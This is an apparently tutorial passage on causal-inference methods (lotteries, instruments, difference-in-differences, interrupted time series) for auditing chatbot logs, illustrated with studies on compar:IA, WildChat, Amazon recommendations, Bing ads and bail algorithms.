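The public log marks the stored answers but doesn't show which fresh answers could have been stored ones instead. This matters because a prompt that nobody had sent before could only get a fresh answer, and new prompts differ from repeated ones. Chen and colleagues therefore applied the platform's published matching rule to the log. They counted an answer as eligible if the same model had already written a fresh answer to the same opening prompt and the prompt had been sent in the previous 48 hours. This gave 11,699 eligible answers to 1,077 different prompts, and 65% of those answers were stored ones. The reconstruction is imperfect because the log contains no earlier fresh answer for 6% of all stored answers, probably because the public release omits some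 conversations.

If the draw was random, stored and fresh answers should have gone to similar visitors in similar circumstances. Chen and colleagues checked this in two ways:

| Characteristic | Stored minus fresh, same week | Stored minus fresh, same week, model and prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Visitor chose the models | +5.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Science or technology topic | −2.4 points | 0.0 points |
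| Answer shown on the right | −0.6 points | −0.7 points |
| Length of the answer | not compared | +1.3% |
| Length of the model's visible reasoning | not compared | +4.7% |

Among answers from the same week there are some differences, because stored answers were more common for some prompts and models than for others. These differences almost disappear when the model and prompt are also the same. Stored answers came with slightly more reasoning text, but adjusting for length barely changes the results.

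When a stored answer competed with a fresh one, it won only 22% of the 474 decisive votes (those that picked a winner). The main estimate uses 1,005 decisive votes and compares answers to the same prompt. In that estimate, being stored lowered an answer's chance of winning by 25.8 percentage points (95% interval roughly 17 to 34).

Analyzing only decisive votes could be misleading if the delivery changed who voted. The delivery had no detectable effect on the share of conversations that ended without a vote, but it made ties less common among the votes cast. Counting a tie as half a win reduces the penalty to 15.9 points. Across all eligible answers, most of which never received a vote, fresh answers won about 11% of the time and lost about 11% of the time. Stored answers won 1.5 points less often and lost 2.3 points more often.

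Nearly every stored answer copies an earlier fresh one word for word, so Chen and colleagues could also compare how the same text did in each form. The 265 texts that received decisive votes in both forms won 57% of those votes when fresh and 29% when stored. Voters also found the same text less complete and more superficial, and called it incorrect more often, when it appeared all at once. The lottery didn't fully determine which form voters saw, since a text has to be fresh the first time anyone sees it, but differences between texts can't explain the penalty.

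The reason people preferred the fresh answers is less clear. They may have taken the gradual appearance of the text as a sign of effort, or found the text easier to follow. Part of the penalty for stored answers probably comes from seeing a finished answer next to one still being written. When both answers were stored, each still got fewer thumbs-up reactions than fresh answers did, but the difference was about half as large. The ten most frequent prompts account for 62% of the eligible answers, and many are short questions such as the capital of France, so the penalty could differ for a long personal question.

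The compar:IA lottery can't show how a user attribute affects the output, because it varied only the delivery. A similar lottery on a chatbot with memory could help, because a stored answer would draw on another user's notes.

### Waiting for a busy server

Chen and colleagues also wanted to know whether slow answers make people leave. Few people in the lottery asked a second question, whichever answer they got, so the researchers instead used delays caused by congestion. When a provider's computers are busy, the same model takes longer to write the same amount of text.

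They calculated each answer's slowness, or how much longer it took than that model usually needed that month for that much text. They measured congestion as the average slowness of the same model's answers to other people at about the same time. A difficult question may slow its own answer but shouldn't slow other people's. Congestion is thus meant to be an instrument, a variable that shifts the treatment and affects the outcome only through it.

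| | compar:IA | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 324,029 first exchanges | 4,378,514 replies |
| Period over which congestion is averaged | Same day | Same clock hour |
| Users who wrote again | 23.1% | 39.2% |
| Effect of one unit of slowness, all variation | −1.8 points | −1.3 points |
| Effect of one unit of slowness, congestion only | −2.0 points (−4.0 to 0.0) | −1.8 points (−3.2 to −0.4) |

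On compar:IA, one unit means a wait about 2.7 times as long as usual. Doubling the wait would therefore lower the chance of a second question by a little over one point. Most of the loss came from the slowest fifth of conversations. Slowness had no detectable effect on votes, but a vote compares two answers, so it can't reflect a delay that affects both equally.

This evidence is weaker than the lottery's because nobody assigned congestion at random, and people who use the servers at busy times may differ from those who use them at quiet times. WildChat users sent shorter messages in busy hours, and fewer of them were in the United States. To address this, Chen and colleagues compared different models within the same clock hour. The difference in message length disappeared, but nearly half of the difference in location remained.

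Congestion may also affect users in ways other than the wait. On busy days the models on compar:IA wrote less reasoning text, and a blocked server can slow the website. A typical change in congestion on compar:IA lengthened the wait by only about 10% and lowered the chance of a second question by 0.19 points, so the figure for a doubled wait is an extrapolation. In WildChat the estimate depends on which replies are compared. It rises from 1.8 to 6.7 points when the replies come from the same hashed address, and for GPT-4-class models alone it is 1.3 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Long waits probably drive some people away, but the size of the effect is quite uncertain.

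### An update and two language groups

Most changes to a platform reach everyone on the same day. Suppose that on 1 June a company updates a chatbot that people use in English and Polish, and an auditor wants to know how the update affected refusals.

| Refusal rate | March | April | May | June | July | August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English prompts | 4.8% | 5.0% | 5.2% | 6.4% | 6.6% | 6.8% |
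| Polish prompts | 6.8% | 7.0% | 7.2% | 11.4% | 11.6% | 11.8% |

The average refusal rate for Polish prompts rose from 7.0% before the update to 11.6% after it. Some of that 4.6-point increase would have happened anyway, because refusals were already rising by 0.2 points a month. An interrupted time series removes the earlier trend. For the refusal rate Y in month t, with the update in month t₀ and D equal to 1 from then on, the model is

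Yₜ = β₀ + β₁t + β₂Dₜ + β₃(t − t₀)Dₜ + εₜ

Here β₁ is the earlier trend, β₂ is the jump at the update, β₃ is any change in the slope afterward, and ε is random variation. For Polish, the rate in June would have been 7.4% under the earlier trend but was actually 11.4%, so the jump is 4.0 points. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (2026) uses this model to compare how groups of users on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, changed their activity after ChatGPT's release. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) applies it to posts from around the release of GPT-5 in a Reddit community of people with AI partners.

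The method assumes that the old trend would have continued without the update, so the estimate includes the effect of anything else that changed in June. It also requires the right date, which an announcement may not give. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) put the same questions to chatbots every day and found several shifts that lasted days. Claude Opus 5, for instance, gave markedly more neutral answers on five days in the week before Anthropic released its successor, Opus 5.5.

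The English prompts offer a check, because their refusal rate jumped too, by 1.0 point. Difference-in-differences subtracts one group's change from the other's:

(11.6 − 7.0) − (6.6 − 5.0) = 3.0 points

To read this as an effect of the update, the auditor has to assume parallel trends. If the company had kept the old model, the two refusal rates would have changed by the same number of points. With A for English and B for Polish, and "old" and "new" for the two models, the assumption is

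E[Y_after(old) − Y_before(old) | B] = E[Y_after(old) − Y_before(old) | A]

In many applications only one group gets the treatment. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025), for example, compares countries where the petition site Change.org introduced an AI writing feature with countries where it did not. In the invented case both groups got the update, so the 3.0 points are the update's effect on Polish prompts minus its effect on English ones. If the update caused all of the rise in English refusals, it added 1.0 point in English and 4.0 in Polish. If the English rise came instead from a news story about a dangerous drug that led people in both languages to ask riskier questions, the update added nothing in English and 3.0 points in Polish. Either way, the update widened the gap by 3.0 points, which is what an auditor of unequal treatment wants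 to know.

This is an effect on the output. The design shows how the update changed the effect of writing in Polish, but it doesn't explain the 2.0-point gap that existed before the update. Polish speakers may have been asking riskier questions all along.

The parallel-trends assumption is easier to check in a study of the output, because a complete log shows any change in what people asked. If a Polish television program about painkillers aired in June, any effect on people's questions should appear in the prompts, and the auditor can weight the later prompts to match the earlier mix. Similar trends from March to May support the assumption but don't guarantee similar trends in June.

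The two groups also started at different levels, so the estimate depends on whether the comparison uses percentage points or proportions. English refusals rose by 32%, from 5.0% to 6.6%. If the news story had raised Polish refusals by the same proportion, they would have reached 9.2%, and the update would account for only 2.4 points. *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, argues more generally that if two groups already look different, it is harder to justify assuming that they would have changed alike.

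*Disentangling Answer Engine Optimization from Platform Growth* (2026) examines whether changing a company's web pages to suit chatbots brought more visitors from ChatGPT. Between January and May 2026, visits to the changed pages grew 6.1-fold and visits to the others 3.5-fold, so the estimated effect is a factor of 1.75. But the ratio of visits to the changed pages to visits to the others had already doubled between July and October 2025, well before the comparison period, so the parallel trends assumption looks doubtful.

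An auditor who can send the same scripted prompts before and after a release doesn't need to assume that users' requests stayed the same. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) did this with conversations about abortion, using Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July. When the script presented the user as strongly liberal, Grok 3 took a position in 4% of its first answers and 56% of its third answers. For Grok 4.3, the figures were 34% and 30%. The release therefore made the model more likely to take a position in its first answer to this user and less likely to do so in its third. An auditor would still need logs to measure how often real users encounter this difference.

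Drift without an announced update is harder to study because there is no known date to compare before and after. Chu and colleagues reanalyzed the four-week decline in GPT-4.1's follow-up questions, this time allowing for differences between individual users. The decline remained statistically significant for messages about outside distress and for requests for help. For messages about inner distress, follow-up questions still declined, but no longer by a statistically significant amount, so the evidence there is weaker than it appeared in the first analysis.

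### The diversity of what users write

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) used version changes to study whether chatbots narrow the range of their users' ideas. They propose that chatbots learn beliefs from people, repeat those beliefs to users who trust them, and then relearn the beliefs from newer data. Over many rounds, a population could settle on a narrow and possibly false set of ideas. An early sign would be less variety in users' own messages, especially after a switch to a model trained on more recent human data.

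They looked for this in the original release of WildChat. A language model listed the concepts in each conversation, about 5.4 million in all, and an algorithm arranged them in a tree, with specific concepts at the tips and general clusters above them. For two randomly chosen concepts u and v, let s(u, v) be the share of the tree that lies within the smallest cluster containing both. With N concepts in the tree, their main measure, lineage diversity, is

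D = 1 − log E[1 / s(u, v)] / log N

The measure is 1 if the concepts are all unrelated and 0 if they are all the same. The main analysis covers only the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

Qiu and colleagues used a regression kink design, which fits a separate curve on each side of a date and tests whether the slope changes there, much like a test of β₃ in the interrupted time series. On the main measure, diversity turned downward at all three version changes they could test, one for GPT-4 and two for GPT-3.5 Turbo. They used the dates when the WildChat site switched versions, usually some time after OpenAI released them, so launch publicity is a less likely explanation. Over the whole year, diversity fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

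The design assumes that everything else changes smoothly around the switch. Qiu and colleagues describe WildChat as free of self-selection, which is hard to reconcile with Ai2's warning about who uses the site. A few people can also dominate the data. According to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), fiction makes up 34% of the WildChat conversations it examined, but only 7.1% when each user is limited to one conversation. Bulk prompts from identical templates make up 39% of the larger release, by Hicke and Tomlinson's count. Qiu and colleagues removed nearly 98,000 conversations that looked like templated bulk prompts, but their filter wouldn't catch a prolific user who writes every prompt by hand.

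One enthusiast can make a log much less diverse without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 1,000 conversations are spread evenly over 100 topics, so two randomly chosen conversations share a topic about 1% of the time. After a version change, an enthusiast arrives and adds 250 conversations about a single fictional world. The chance that two conversations share a topic rises to about 5%.

The best check is to follow the same users over time. Qiu and colleagues did this for the most active 1%, testing whether a person's diversity was lower after more version changes, with adjustments for time, language and other factors. All six analyses gave negative estimates, but only two were statistically significant. The result for the main measure was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07), and one of the alternatives had a p-value of 0.98. The small number of version changes is another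 weakness. Even with thousands of observations, anything else that happened to most users around the same few dates would look like an effect of the new versions.

The aggregate drops are therefore really in the log, but a changing mix of users could explain much of them. Even a clear drop within individual users wouldn't establish the feedback loop, because a new model version also differs in ability, style and how often it refuses. Qiu and colleagues say they don't yet know why the drops occur, call their evidence preliminary and recommend randomized trials.

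The same version changes could help answer the question about the model's output. The auditor would measure the model's refusal rate instead of the diversity of users' messages, and compare language groups before and after each switch, as in the invented example.

### A global rollout with no control group

When a company gives every user a new model on the same day, no users remain on the old model for comparison. *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (Tribbia, 2026), a paper from Google, proposes comparing users of the same version who do different tasks. If an update improves coding more than creative writing, programmers benefit more than novelists. Marketing and press coverage at the launch would ideally affect both groups equally.

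For user i and version v, the quality that the user experiences is

Q = Σ w_c × q_c,v

where w_c is the share of the user's activity devoted to task c and q_c,v is a quality rating for that task. The shares come from the user's first weeks and then stay fixed. Otherwise, a user who started coding more because the model had improved would seem to have been a programmer all along. The method subtracts the average Q for each version and tests whether users with above-average values are more active, adjusting for subscription type and earlier activity.

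Tribbia tested this method only on synthetic data, covering 100,000 users over 26 weeks. It recovered 81% to 88% of the effect on active days that he had built into the data. It recovered 63% without version controls, and 62% with current task shares instead of fixed ones. Noise in the task shares explains most of the shortfall in the main analysis, and dividing by an estimate of their reliability, 0.861, brought the result to 102%. The same correction made the estimate for session length worse, because it was already almost exactly right.

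These results show that the calculation works when its assumptions hold. They can't show that the assumptions hold for a real chatbot, and one of them deserves particular suspicion. In the synthetic data, the rating for coding rises from 3.50 to 4.41 and the rating for creative writing from 2.79 to 3.77. Considering only these two tasks:

| User | Quality before | Quality after | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
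| 80% coding, 20% writing | 3.36 | 4.28 | 0.92 |
| 20% coding, 80% writing | 2.93 | 3.90 | 0.97 |
| Difference | 0.43 | 0.38 | −0.04 |

The programmer has the higher quality score in both periods, even though the writer's score improved slightly more. A comparison within each version therefore depends mainly on whether programmers use the chatbot more than writers do, and they might do so because they have it open at work. Tribbia acknowledges that the method fails if one group's activity changes differently from the other's for reasons unrelated to quality. He tried to test for this using the next version's ratings, which shouldn't affect present behavior, but they were so closely correlated with the current ratings (0.97) that the test was uninformative.

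Tribbia's method estimates an effect on the user. The quality scores could also show which groups of users benefited more from an update because of the tasks they do. To estimate how a user attribute affects the output, the auditor would still need quality ratings for comparable requests from each group.

### Engagement with Elon Musk's posts

On 13 July 2024, Elon Musk, the owner of the social media platform X, endorsed Donald Trump for president. Graham and Andrejevic (2024) found that engagement with Musk's posts then rose much more than engagement with other prominent political accounts. Their data run from January to 25 October 2024.

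| | Musk | Other accounts | Musk's growth factor divided by theirs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views | +138% | +57% | 1.52 |
| Retweets | +238% | +152% | 1.34 |
| Likes | +186% | +130% | 1.24 |

Graham and Andrejevic suspected that X had changed its ranking algorithm to favor Elon Musk, but stressed that nobody could confirm this without access to the company's systems. *New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X* (Iyer, 2024) describes their method. They first searched Musk's figures for the date of the sharpest break using CUSUM, which adds up deviations from the average. They then ran a difference-in-differences analysis around that date and estimated that Musk gained about 6.4 million views beyond the increase for other accounts. Choosing a date because the figures jump there, then testing the jump on the same figures, tends to make the jump look more surprising than it is.

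The problem of scale is severe because Musk started with far more views than the other accounts. If the percentages and the 6.4 million were calculated from the same averages, his posts had about 4.8 million views each before the break. At the other accounts' growth rate, they would have gained 2.7 million, which leaves a gain of about 3.9 million unexplained.

The date is a more serious problem, because Musk made his endorsement shortly after a gunman tried to assassinate Trump. *Sympathy over Polarization* (2025) found that social media posts about the attempt surged, while posts about controversies surrounding Trump declined markedly. People may have sought out Musk's posts because he had just become a leading figure in the biggest story in the country. An unchanged algorithm that promotes popular posts would then have amplified that interest. The news may have affected Musk's account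 and the others differently, which would violate the parallel trends assumption.

A second analysis compared five accounts aligned with each party. Republican accounts gained about 952,300 more views, but retweets did not differ significantly by party. A blog post named after the working paper, *Potential Algorithmic Bias on X During the 2024 U.S. Election*, criticizes this comparison because the Democrats were all lawmakers or political leaders, while the Republicans were commentators and Donald Trump Jr. It adds that the working paper never mentions the assassination attempt, although the two researchers' own article about their findings does. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, a study of Twitter feeds from after Musk bought the company but before he renamed it X, also found that right-leaning accounts reached more people, but probably because they posted more agitating content and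 received attention from Musk, and not necessarily because of their politics.

In a 2026 article, Graham places the finding alongside a 2023 randomized experiment on 4,965 X users, in which the algorithmic feed showed more right-leaning content than a chronological one. The experiment supports the idea that the feed favored the right, but it ran too early to show that X changed anything in July 2024.

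View counts also combine the two causal questions, since they depend on both what the feed shows people and what people look for. To isolate the effect on the output, an auditor would need a log of the posts that X considered for each user's feed, the information it used to rank them and the order it chose. The auditor could then check whether posts with the same recorded information ranked higher after 13 July if Musk had written them. X published some of its ranking code, but when the blog post appeared in 2024, X had not publicly updated that code since July 2023.

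## Instrumental variables

A company can offer a new feature to a random set of users, but it usually can't control which of them use it. People who use the feature probably differ from people who ignore it, so comparing the two groups would be misleading even though the offer was random. *Counterfactual Prediction with Deep Instrumental Variables Networks* (Hartford, Lewis and colleagues, 2016) describes the same problem in medicine. A trial makes a treatment available to a random sample of patients, and some of them don't take it, perhaps because it causes discomfort. The solution is to use the random offer as an instrument, so that the estimate relies only on the variation in treatment that the offer produced.

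### The conditions and the ratio

An instrument has to meet four conditions:

- Relevance: it shifts the treatment. More patients must take the drug when the trial offers it.
- Independence: it is as good as randomly assigned. Patients with an offer must be like patients without one.
- Exclusion: it affects the outcome only through the treatment. An offer must do nothing for a patient who doesn't take the drug.
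- Monotonicity: it pushes no one the opposite way. No patient may turn down the drug because the trial offered it.

An analyst can use logs to confirm relevance and test independence, the latter by comparing recorded characteristics across values of the instrument. Exclusion and monotonicity concern what people would have done had the instrument taken a different value, which logs don't record, so the analyst has to argue for them.

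Let Z be 1 for people with the offer and 0 for people without it, T the treatment and Y the outcome. Some people get the treatment with or without the offer, and some never get it. The rest, called compliers, get it only if they have the offer. The offer changes nothing for anyone but the compliers, so they account for the whole difference in outcomes:

E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0] = (share of compliers) × E[Y(1) − Y(0) | compliers]

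They also account for the whole difference in treatment, so E[T | Z = 1] − E[T | Z = 0] is the share of compliers. Dividing one by the other gives

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | compliers] = { E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0] } / { E[T | Z = 1] − E[T | Z = 0] }

Statisticians call this ratio the Wald estimator. It estimates a local average treatment effect, "local" because it covers only the compliers.

### A rollout of chatbot memory

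Suppose that a company introduces chatbot memory over several weeks, picking more accounts at random each week. Once an account has the feature, the system can add a stored profile of the user to the model's input. An auditor compares accounts that have the feature with accounts that are still waiting, using conversations from the same week. The model sees a profile in 10% of conversations from waiting accounts, whose owners joined an earlier trial, and in 60% of conversations from accounts with the feature. The refusal rates are 4.0% and 5.0%. The ratio is

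(5.0 − 4.0) / (0.60 − 0.10) = 2.0 points

Seeing the profile therefore raises the refusal rate by 2 percentage points in the conversations where the rollout made the difference. The numbers behind this result, for 1,000 conversations, might be:

| When the model sees a profile | Conversations | Refusals while waiting | Refusals with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 100 | 8 | 8 |
| Only with the feature (compliers) | 500 | 20 | 30 |
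| Never | 400 | 12 | 12 |
| All | 1,000 | 40 (4.0%) | 50 (5.0%) |

A simple comparison within the accounts that have the feature would give a different answer. The system refuses 38 of the 600 conversations with a profile (6.3%) and 12 of the 400 without one (3.0%). That 3.3-point gap overstates the effect of having a profile, because people with profiles were already making riskier requests.

The auditor can't tell from the log which conversations belong to compliers, but can still work out their refusal rates. Waiting accounts have 900 conversations without a profile, including 32 refusals. In accounts with the feature, 400 of every 1,000 conversations never have a profile, and these include 12 refusals. Subtracting these leaves 500 complier conversations with 20 refusals, so the compliers' refusal rate without a profile is 4%.

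The estimate doesn't cover the 40% of conversations that never have a profile. Some of those users may have switched memory off because their conversations are sensitive, and a profile could affect refusals quite differently for them. If the company is considering making memory compulsory, it should worry about this group in particular.

This is the effect of a whole profile on the output, not of one user attribute. An auditor interested in stored notes about heavy drinking could calculate the ratio using only accounts that had such a note before the rollout reached them, but the result would still include the effect of everything else in those profiles.

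Monotonicity could fail if the company sent a privacy notice with the feature and some members of the earlier trial responded by switching memory off. Suppose the rollout adds a profile to 55% of conversations and removes one from 5%. The share with a profile still rises from 10% to 60%. If seeing a profile adds 2 points to refusals in the larger group and 6 points in the smaller one, the ratio is (0.55 × 2 − 0.05 × 6) / 0.50, or 1.6 points, which is lower than the true effect in either group.

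### A release that changes several things

Now suppose that the rollout also moved each account to a newer model version, which refuses 0.6 points more often whether or not it sees a profile. The profile then accounts for only 0.4 points of the rise in refusals, and its true effect on compliers is 0.4 / 0.50, or 0.8 points. The auditor would still calculate 2.0, because the ratio attributes everything to the profile:

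ratio = effect on compliers + (direct effect of the release / share of compliers) = 0.8 + 0.6 / 0.50

Recording the model version in the log wouldn't solve this, because every account with the feature has the new version and every waiting account has the old one. The company could have avoided the problem by introducing the two changes to separately chosen random groups.

The auditor can check exclusion by looking at people who had switched memory off before the rollout. The profile can't affect their conversations, so their refusal rate should be the same whether or not their accounts have the feature. If it is 0.6 points higher with the feature, exclusion has failed. The auditor could subtract the 0.6 points, but only by assuming that the new version affects everyone equally.

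Exclusion can fail even if the model stays the same. People who hear that a chatbot will remember them may ask more personal questions, and the system may refuse those questions more often. A release may also bring a new safety filter, new instructions to the model or a new layout, and an outsider may not know about all of these changes. Exclusion is similarly doubtful for the congestion that Chen and colleagues used as an instrument for waiting.

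Some companies randomize access to one tool at a time, which makes exclusion easier to defend. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied customer service at the online retailer Alibaba, where randomly chosen human agents got an AI assistant that drafted diagnoses and solutions. Agents could ignore the drafts, so Ni and colleagues used access as an instrument for use. They found that the assistant shortened chats and raised customers' ratings, but had no significant effect on how often customers came back with the same problem within three days. Among the agents with the best earlier ratings, ratings fell and customers came back more often.

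Exclusion needs checking even for these effects on people. Alibaba's agents handle several chats at once, so an agent who saves time by using the assistant in one chat may reply faster in another without using it there. An analysis that counted use chat by chat would then overstate the benefit of each use.

### Weak instruments

A weak instrument barely shifts the treatment, so the ratio's denominator is close to zero. Suppose the memory rollout covers 10,000 conversations from accounts with the feature and 10,000 from accounts still waiting for it, each from a different person. With the original figures, the 95% interval around the 2-point estimate runs from about 0.9 to 3.1 points. If the rollout had raised the share of conversations with a profile only from 10% to 12%, the interval would extend about 27 points on either side of the estimate.

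More data would narrow the interval but wouldn't remove the bias if exclusion fails. The newer model version's 0.6 points add 1.2 points to the ratio when half of the conversations are compliers, and 30 points when only 2% are. A violation too small to notice in the refusal rates can therefore produce a large false effect.

### Recommendation clicks on Amazon

In *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015) studied browsing logs in which about 30% of visits to Amazon's product pages came from clicks on recommendations. The recommendations may not have caused all of these visits, since someone who is shopping for winter gloves and clicks on a recommended hat might otherwise have searched for a hat.

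The logs came from 2.1 million people who had installed Microsoft's Bing Toolbar and agreed to share their browsing history. They cover 23.4 million visits to 1.38 million products between September 2013 and May 2014. Amazon's web addresses contain codes that show whether a visitor arrived from a search, a recommendation or somewhere else.

Sharma and colleagues used sudden surges in visits to one product as an instrument. The treatment was seeing that product's page, and the outcome was clicking on a recommendation there. For example, the book *Tenth of December* attracted many visitors after its author, George Saunders, appeared on television. But the appearance may also have made people want his other books, which Amazon recommended on the same page. The exclusion restriction would then fail, because some people who clicked on those books would have looked for them anyway.

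They looked for days on which a product got at least five times its median traffic, five times the previous day's traffic and five times the previous week's average. They found 4,774 surges affecting 4,126 products. To deal with the problem of Saunders' other books, they kept only surges during which direct visits to the recommended products, such as visits from searches, stayed fairly steady. About 90% met this condition.

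Every 100 extra visits to a product page came with about 3 extra clicks on its recommendations. Sharma and colleagues then applied this rate to ordinary traffic from the week before each surge. For instance, if a page had 1,000 ordinary visits and the log showed 120 clicks on its recommendations, the recommendations would have caused about 30 of those clicks, and the other 90 would have been visits people would have made anyway. Across their sample, about 25% of the clicks were causal by this calculation, and at least 75% would probably have happened without the recommendations.

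The filter for steady demand is loose. It lets direct visits to a recommended product vary by up to 30% of the size of the surge, which is ten times the estimated click rate. When Sharma and colleagues inspected examples, the accepted surges usually looked right. A stricter filter mostly leaves recommended products that hardly anyone visits, which biases the estimate downward. Steady direct traffic is also imperfect evidence of steady demand, because a person who would have searched for another of Saunders' books may click the recommendation instead.

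The compliers here are people who visited because of a surge. Someone who follows a link to one particular book may be less inclined to browse than an ordinary visitor. If so, the 25% is too low for ordinary traffic. Sharma and colleagues, however, regard it as an upper bound, because people would search more if Amazon removed all its recommendations. Applied to all recommendation traffic, their estimate implies that recommendations cause about 8% of visits. In a randomized experiment on a Latin American shopping site, recommendations increased page views by 5% to 9%, which is reassuring, although the two sites may differ.

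To study the output this way, an auditor would need an event that changes the information a system receives about its users without changing what they ask. Suppose a chatbot company updates the database it uses to guess locations from internet addresses, and the update assigns some addresses to a new region, though the users haven't moved. The update could serve as an instrument for the location the model receives, provided the company doesn't also use location to choose the model or the safety rules.

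### Old experiments as instruments

The top advertisement on a search page gets more clicks partly because of its position and partly because it is what people were looking for. Someone who searches for "Coke" is likely to click on an advertisement for Coke, which is also likely to be at the top. *Deep IV* (Hartford, Lewis and colleagues, 2017) separated these two effects using more than 20 million observations from the search engine Bing. The instruments were experiments in which Bing randomly assigned advertiser-query pairs to different scoring algorithms, which changed where the advertisements appeared. The idea for these instruments came from Goldman and Rao's *Experiments as Instruments* (2015).

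Moving from first to second position lowered the click rate by an estimated 70% in a simple regression, but by 12% with the experiments as instruments.

The usual way to handle several instruments is two-stage least squares. The analyst predicts the treatment from the instruments, then estimates how the outcome changes with the predicted treatment. With one yes-or-no instrument and no other variables, this gives the Wald ratio. The standard version assumes straight-line relationships and the same effect for everyone. Hartford and colleagues used neural networks for both stages, so that the effect could vary with the text of the query and the advertiser's web address. For position p, other recorded variables x and experiment z, one network estimates F(p | x, z), the distribution of positions. The other looks for the function h that satisfies

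E[Y | x, z] = ∫ h(p, x) dF(p | x, z)

The difference in h between two positions is the effect of moving from one to the other. When people searched for an advertiser's own brand, position mattered more for small websites than for popular ones.

Weak instruments are more dangerous with flexible networks. If the instruments barely predict position, a flexible network can memorize the position of each advertisement in its training data, and the analysis becomes the confounded comparison it was meant to replace. Hartford and colleagues guard against this by testing each network on data it hasn't seen. Such tests don't protect against a failure of exclusion, which could occur if a new scoring algorithm changes which competing advertisements appear as well as their order.

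Old experiments are mainly useful to people inside the company that ran them. In *Position Effects in Search Advertising and their Moderators*, Narayanan and Kalyanam (2015) consider suitable instruments hard to find in this setting and use a regression discontinuity instead.

A chatbot company could reuse old tests of its safety filters to estimate whether refusals make users leave. It would have to check that the filters changed only whether the model refused, not how it worded its answers. To estimate how a user attribute affects the model's output, it would need old tests that changed a signal of that attribute, such as a test that hid users' names from the model.

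### Outcomes that the log only partly records

An auditor may want to know whether a system treats people alike when they are equally suitable for a decision. Often the log reveals a person's suitability only when the decision went a certain way. In New York City, for example, judges decide whether to release people awaiting trial, and an algorithm can advise them by predicting misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. If a judge keeps someone in jail, nobody learns whether that person would have committed misconduct if released.

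Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, solved this problem using 595,186 cases and 268 judges. They built the algorithm themselves, without race as an input. New York assigns judges to cases more or less at random within a given court and period, and some judges release more people than others. If a judge released everyone, the misconduct rate in that judge's cases would estimate the rate for all defendants. No judge does, so they extrapolated from the trend among actual judges. For example, if misconduct among released defendants were 25% for judges who release 60% of people and 30% for judges who release 80%, a straight line would reach 35% at a release rate of 100%.

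They did this separately for white and Black defendants, and for two quantities:

| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Would commit misconduct if released | 34.6% | 43.6% |
| Would commit misconduct, and the algorithm recommends release | 22.6% | 21.3% |

Dividing the second row by the first shows that, among people who would commit misconduct, the algorithm recommends release for about 65% of white defendants and 49% of Black defendants. Averaged over people who would and wouldn't commit misconduct, the gap is 7.9 points, compared with a raw gap of 10.4, so differences in misconduct explain only about a quarter of the raw gap. Using released defendants alone would have given an estimate 1.2 points lower, so the missing outcomes had a fairly small effect.

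A later paper, *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024), traces such gaps to the inputs. For example, Black defendants are more likely to have a prior felony conviction than white defendants with the same potential for misconduct, which raises their predicted risk. A conventional algorithm gave Black defendants risk scores 2.5 points higher than those of white defendants with equal misconduct potential.

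This approach doesn't require monotonicity, because it estimates rates for all defendants rather than an effect on compliers. It depends instead on the shape of the trend beyond the most lenient judges, some of whom release 85% or more of defendants. It also requires exclusion, which means that judges influence misconduct only by deciding whom to release. Lenient judges might also set easier release conditions, which could affect whether people return to court. Because misconduct includes new arrests, "equal misconduct potential" may not mean equal behavior if the police arrest Black people more readily.

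An auditor can use the method to answer a question about a system's output, and it could work for chatbots. The auditor might want to know whether a chatbot refuses group B's harmless requests more often than group A's, but can learn that a request was harmless only after someone reviews the answer, and refused requests have no answer. If the company randomly assigns requests to several safety filters of varying strictness, the auditor can measure, for each group, how the share of harmless requests among those answered changes as the filters become less strict. Extending that trend to a filter that refuses nothing gives an estimate of how many of each group's requests are harmless.

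### Using the algorithm itself

Some logs can be analyzed without an outside source of randomness. Narita and Yata (2021) point out in *Algorithm is Experiment* that if an algorithm uses only recorded inputs, its decisions are as good as random among cases with the same inputs. A complete log rules out hidden confounding of a chatbot's output for the same reason.

The difficulty is that many algorithms always make the same decision for the same inputs, which leaves nothing to compare. Narita and Yata's solution is to look at cases whose inputs are almost the same. Let A(x) be the probability that the algorithm recommends the treatment for inputs x. They define the approximate propensity score as the average of A in a small region around x, as that region shrinks toward nothing. The score shows where the log contains usable variation:

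- If the algorithm recommends the treatment 30% of the time throughout the region, the score is 0.3.
- If it always makes the same decision throughout the region, the score is 0 or 1, and the log can't reveal the effect there.
- If x lies on a straight border between "always" and "never", the score is 0.5.

A router might send a message to a larger model when its length and difficulty score are both high enough. To estimate how using the larger model affects the output, the auditor runs the router on random points close to each message's length and difficulty score, then averages the decisions. The auditor keeps only messages whose average is strictly between 0 and 1, and uses the router's decision as an instrument for the model that answered, adjusting for the average. An instrument is necessary because the larger model may sometimes be too busy to answer, which makes the threshold fuzzy.

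Narita and Yata applied their method to $10 billion of pandemic relief for American hospitals. To qualify, a hospital had to treat enough low-income patients, provide at least $25,000 of unpaid care per bed and have a profit margin of 3% or less. In a simple regression, each extra $1 million was associated with 5.58 more COVID-19 patients in a hospital. Using eligibility as an instrument without adjusting for the score gave an estimate of 3.25 more. After the adjustment, the estimates ranged from 1.03 to 4.08 fewer patients. Hospitals that qualified had more COVID-19 patients to begin with, which made the unadjusted figures misleading.

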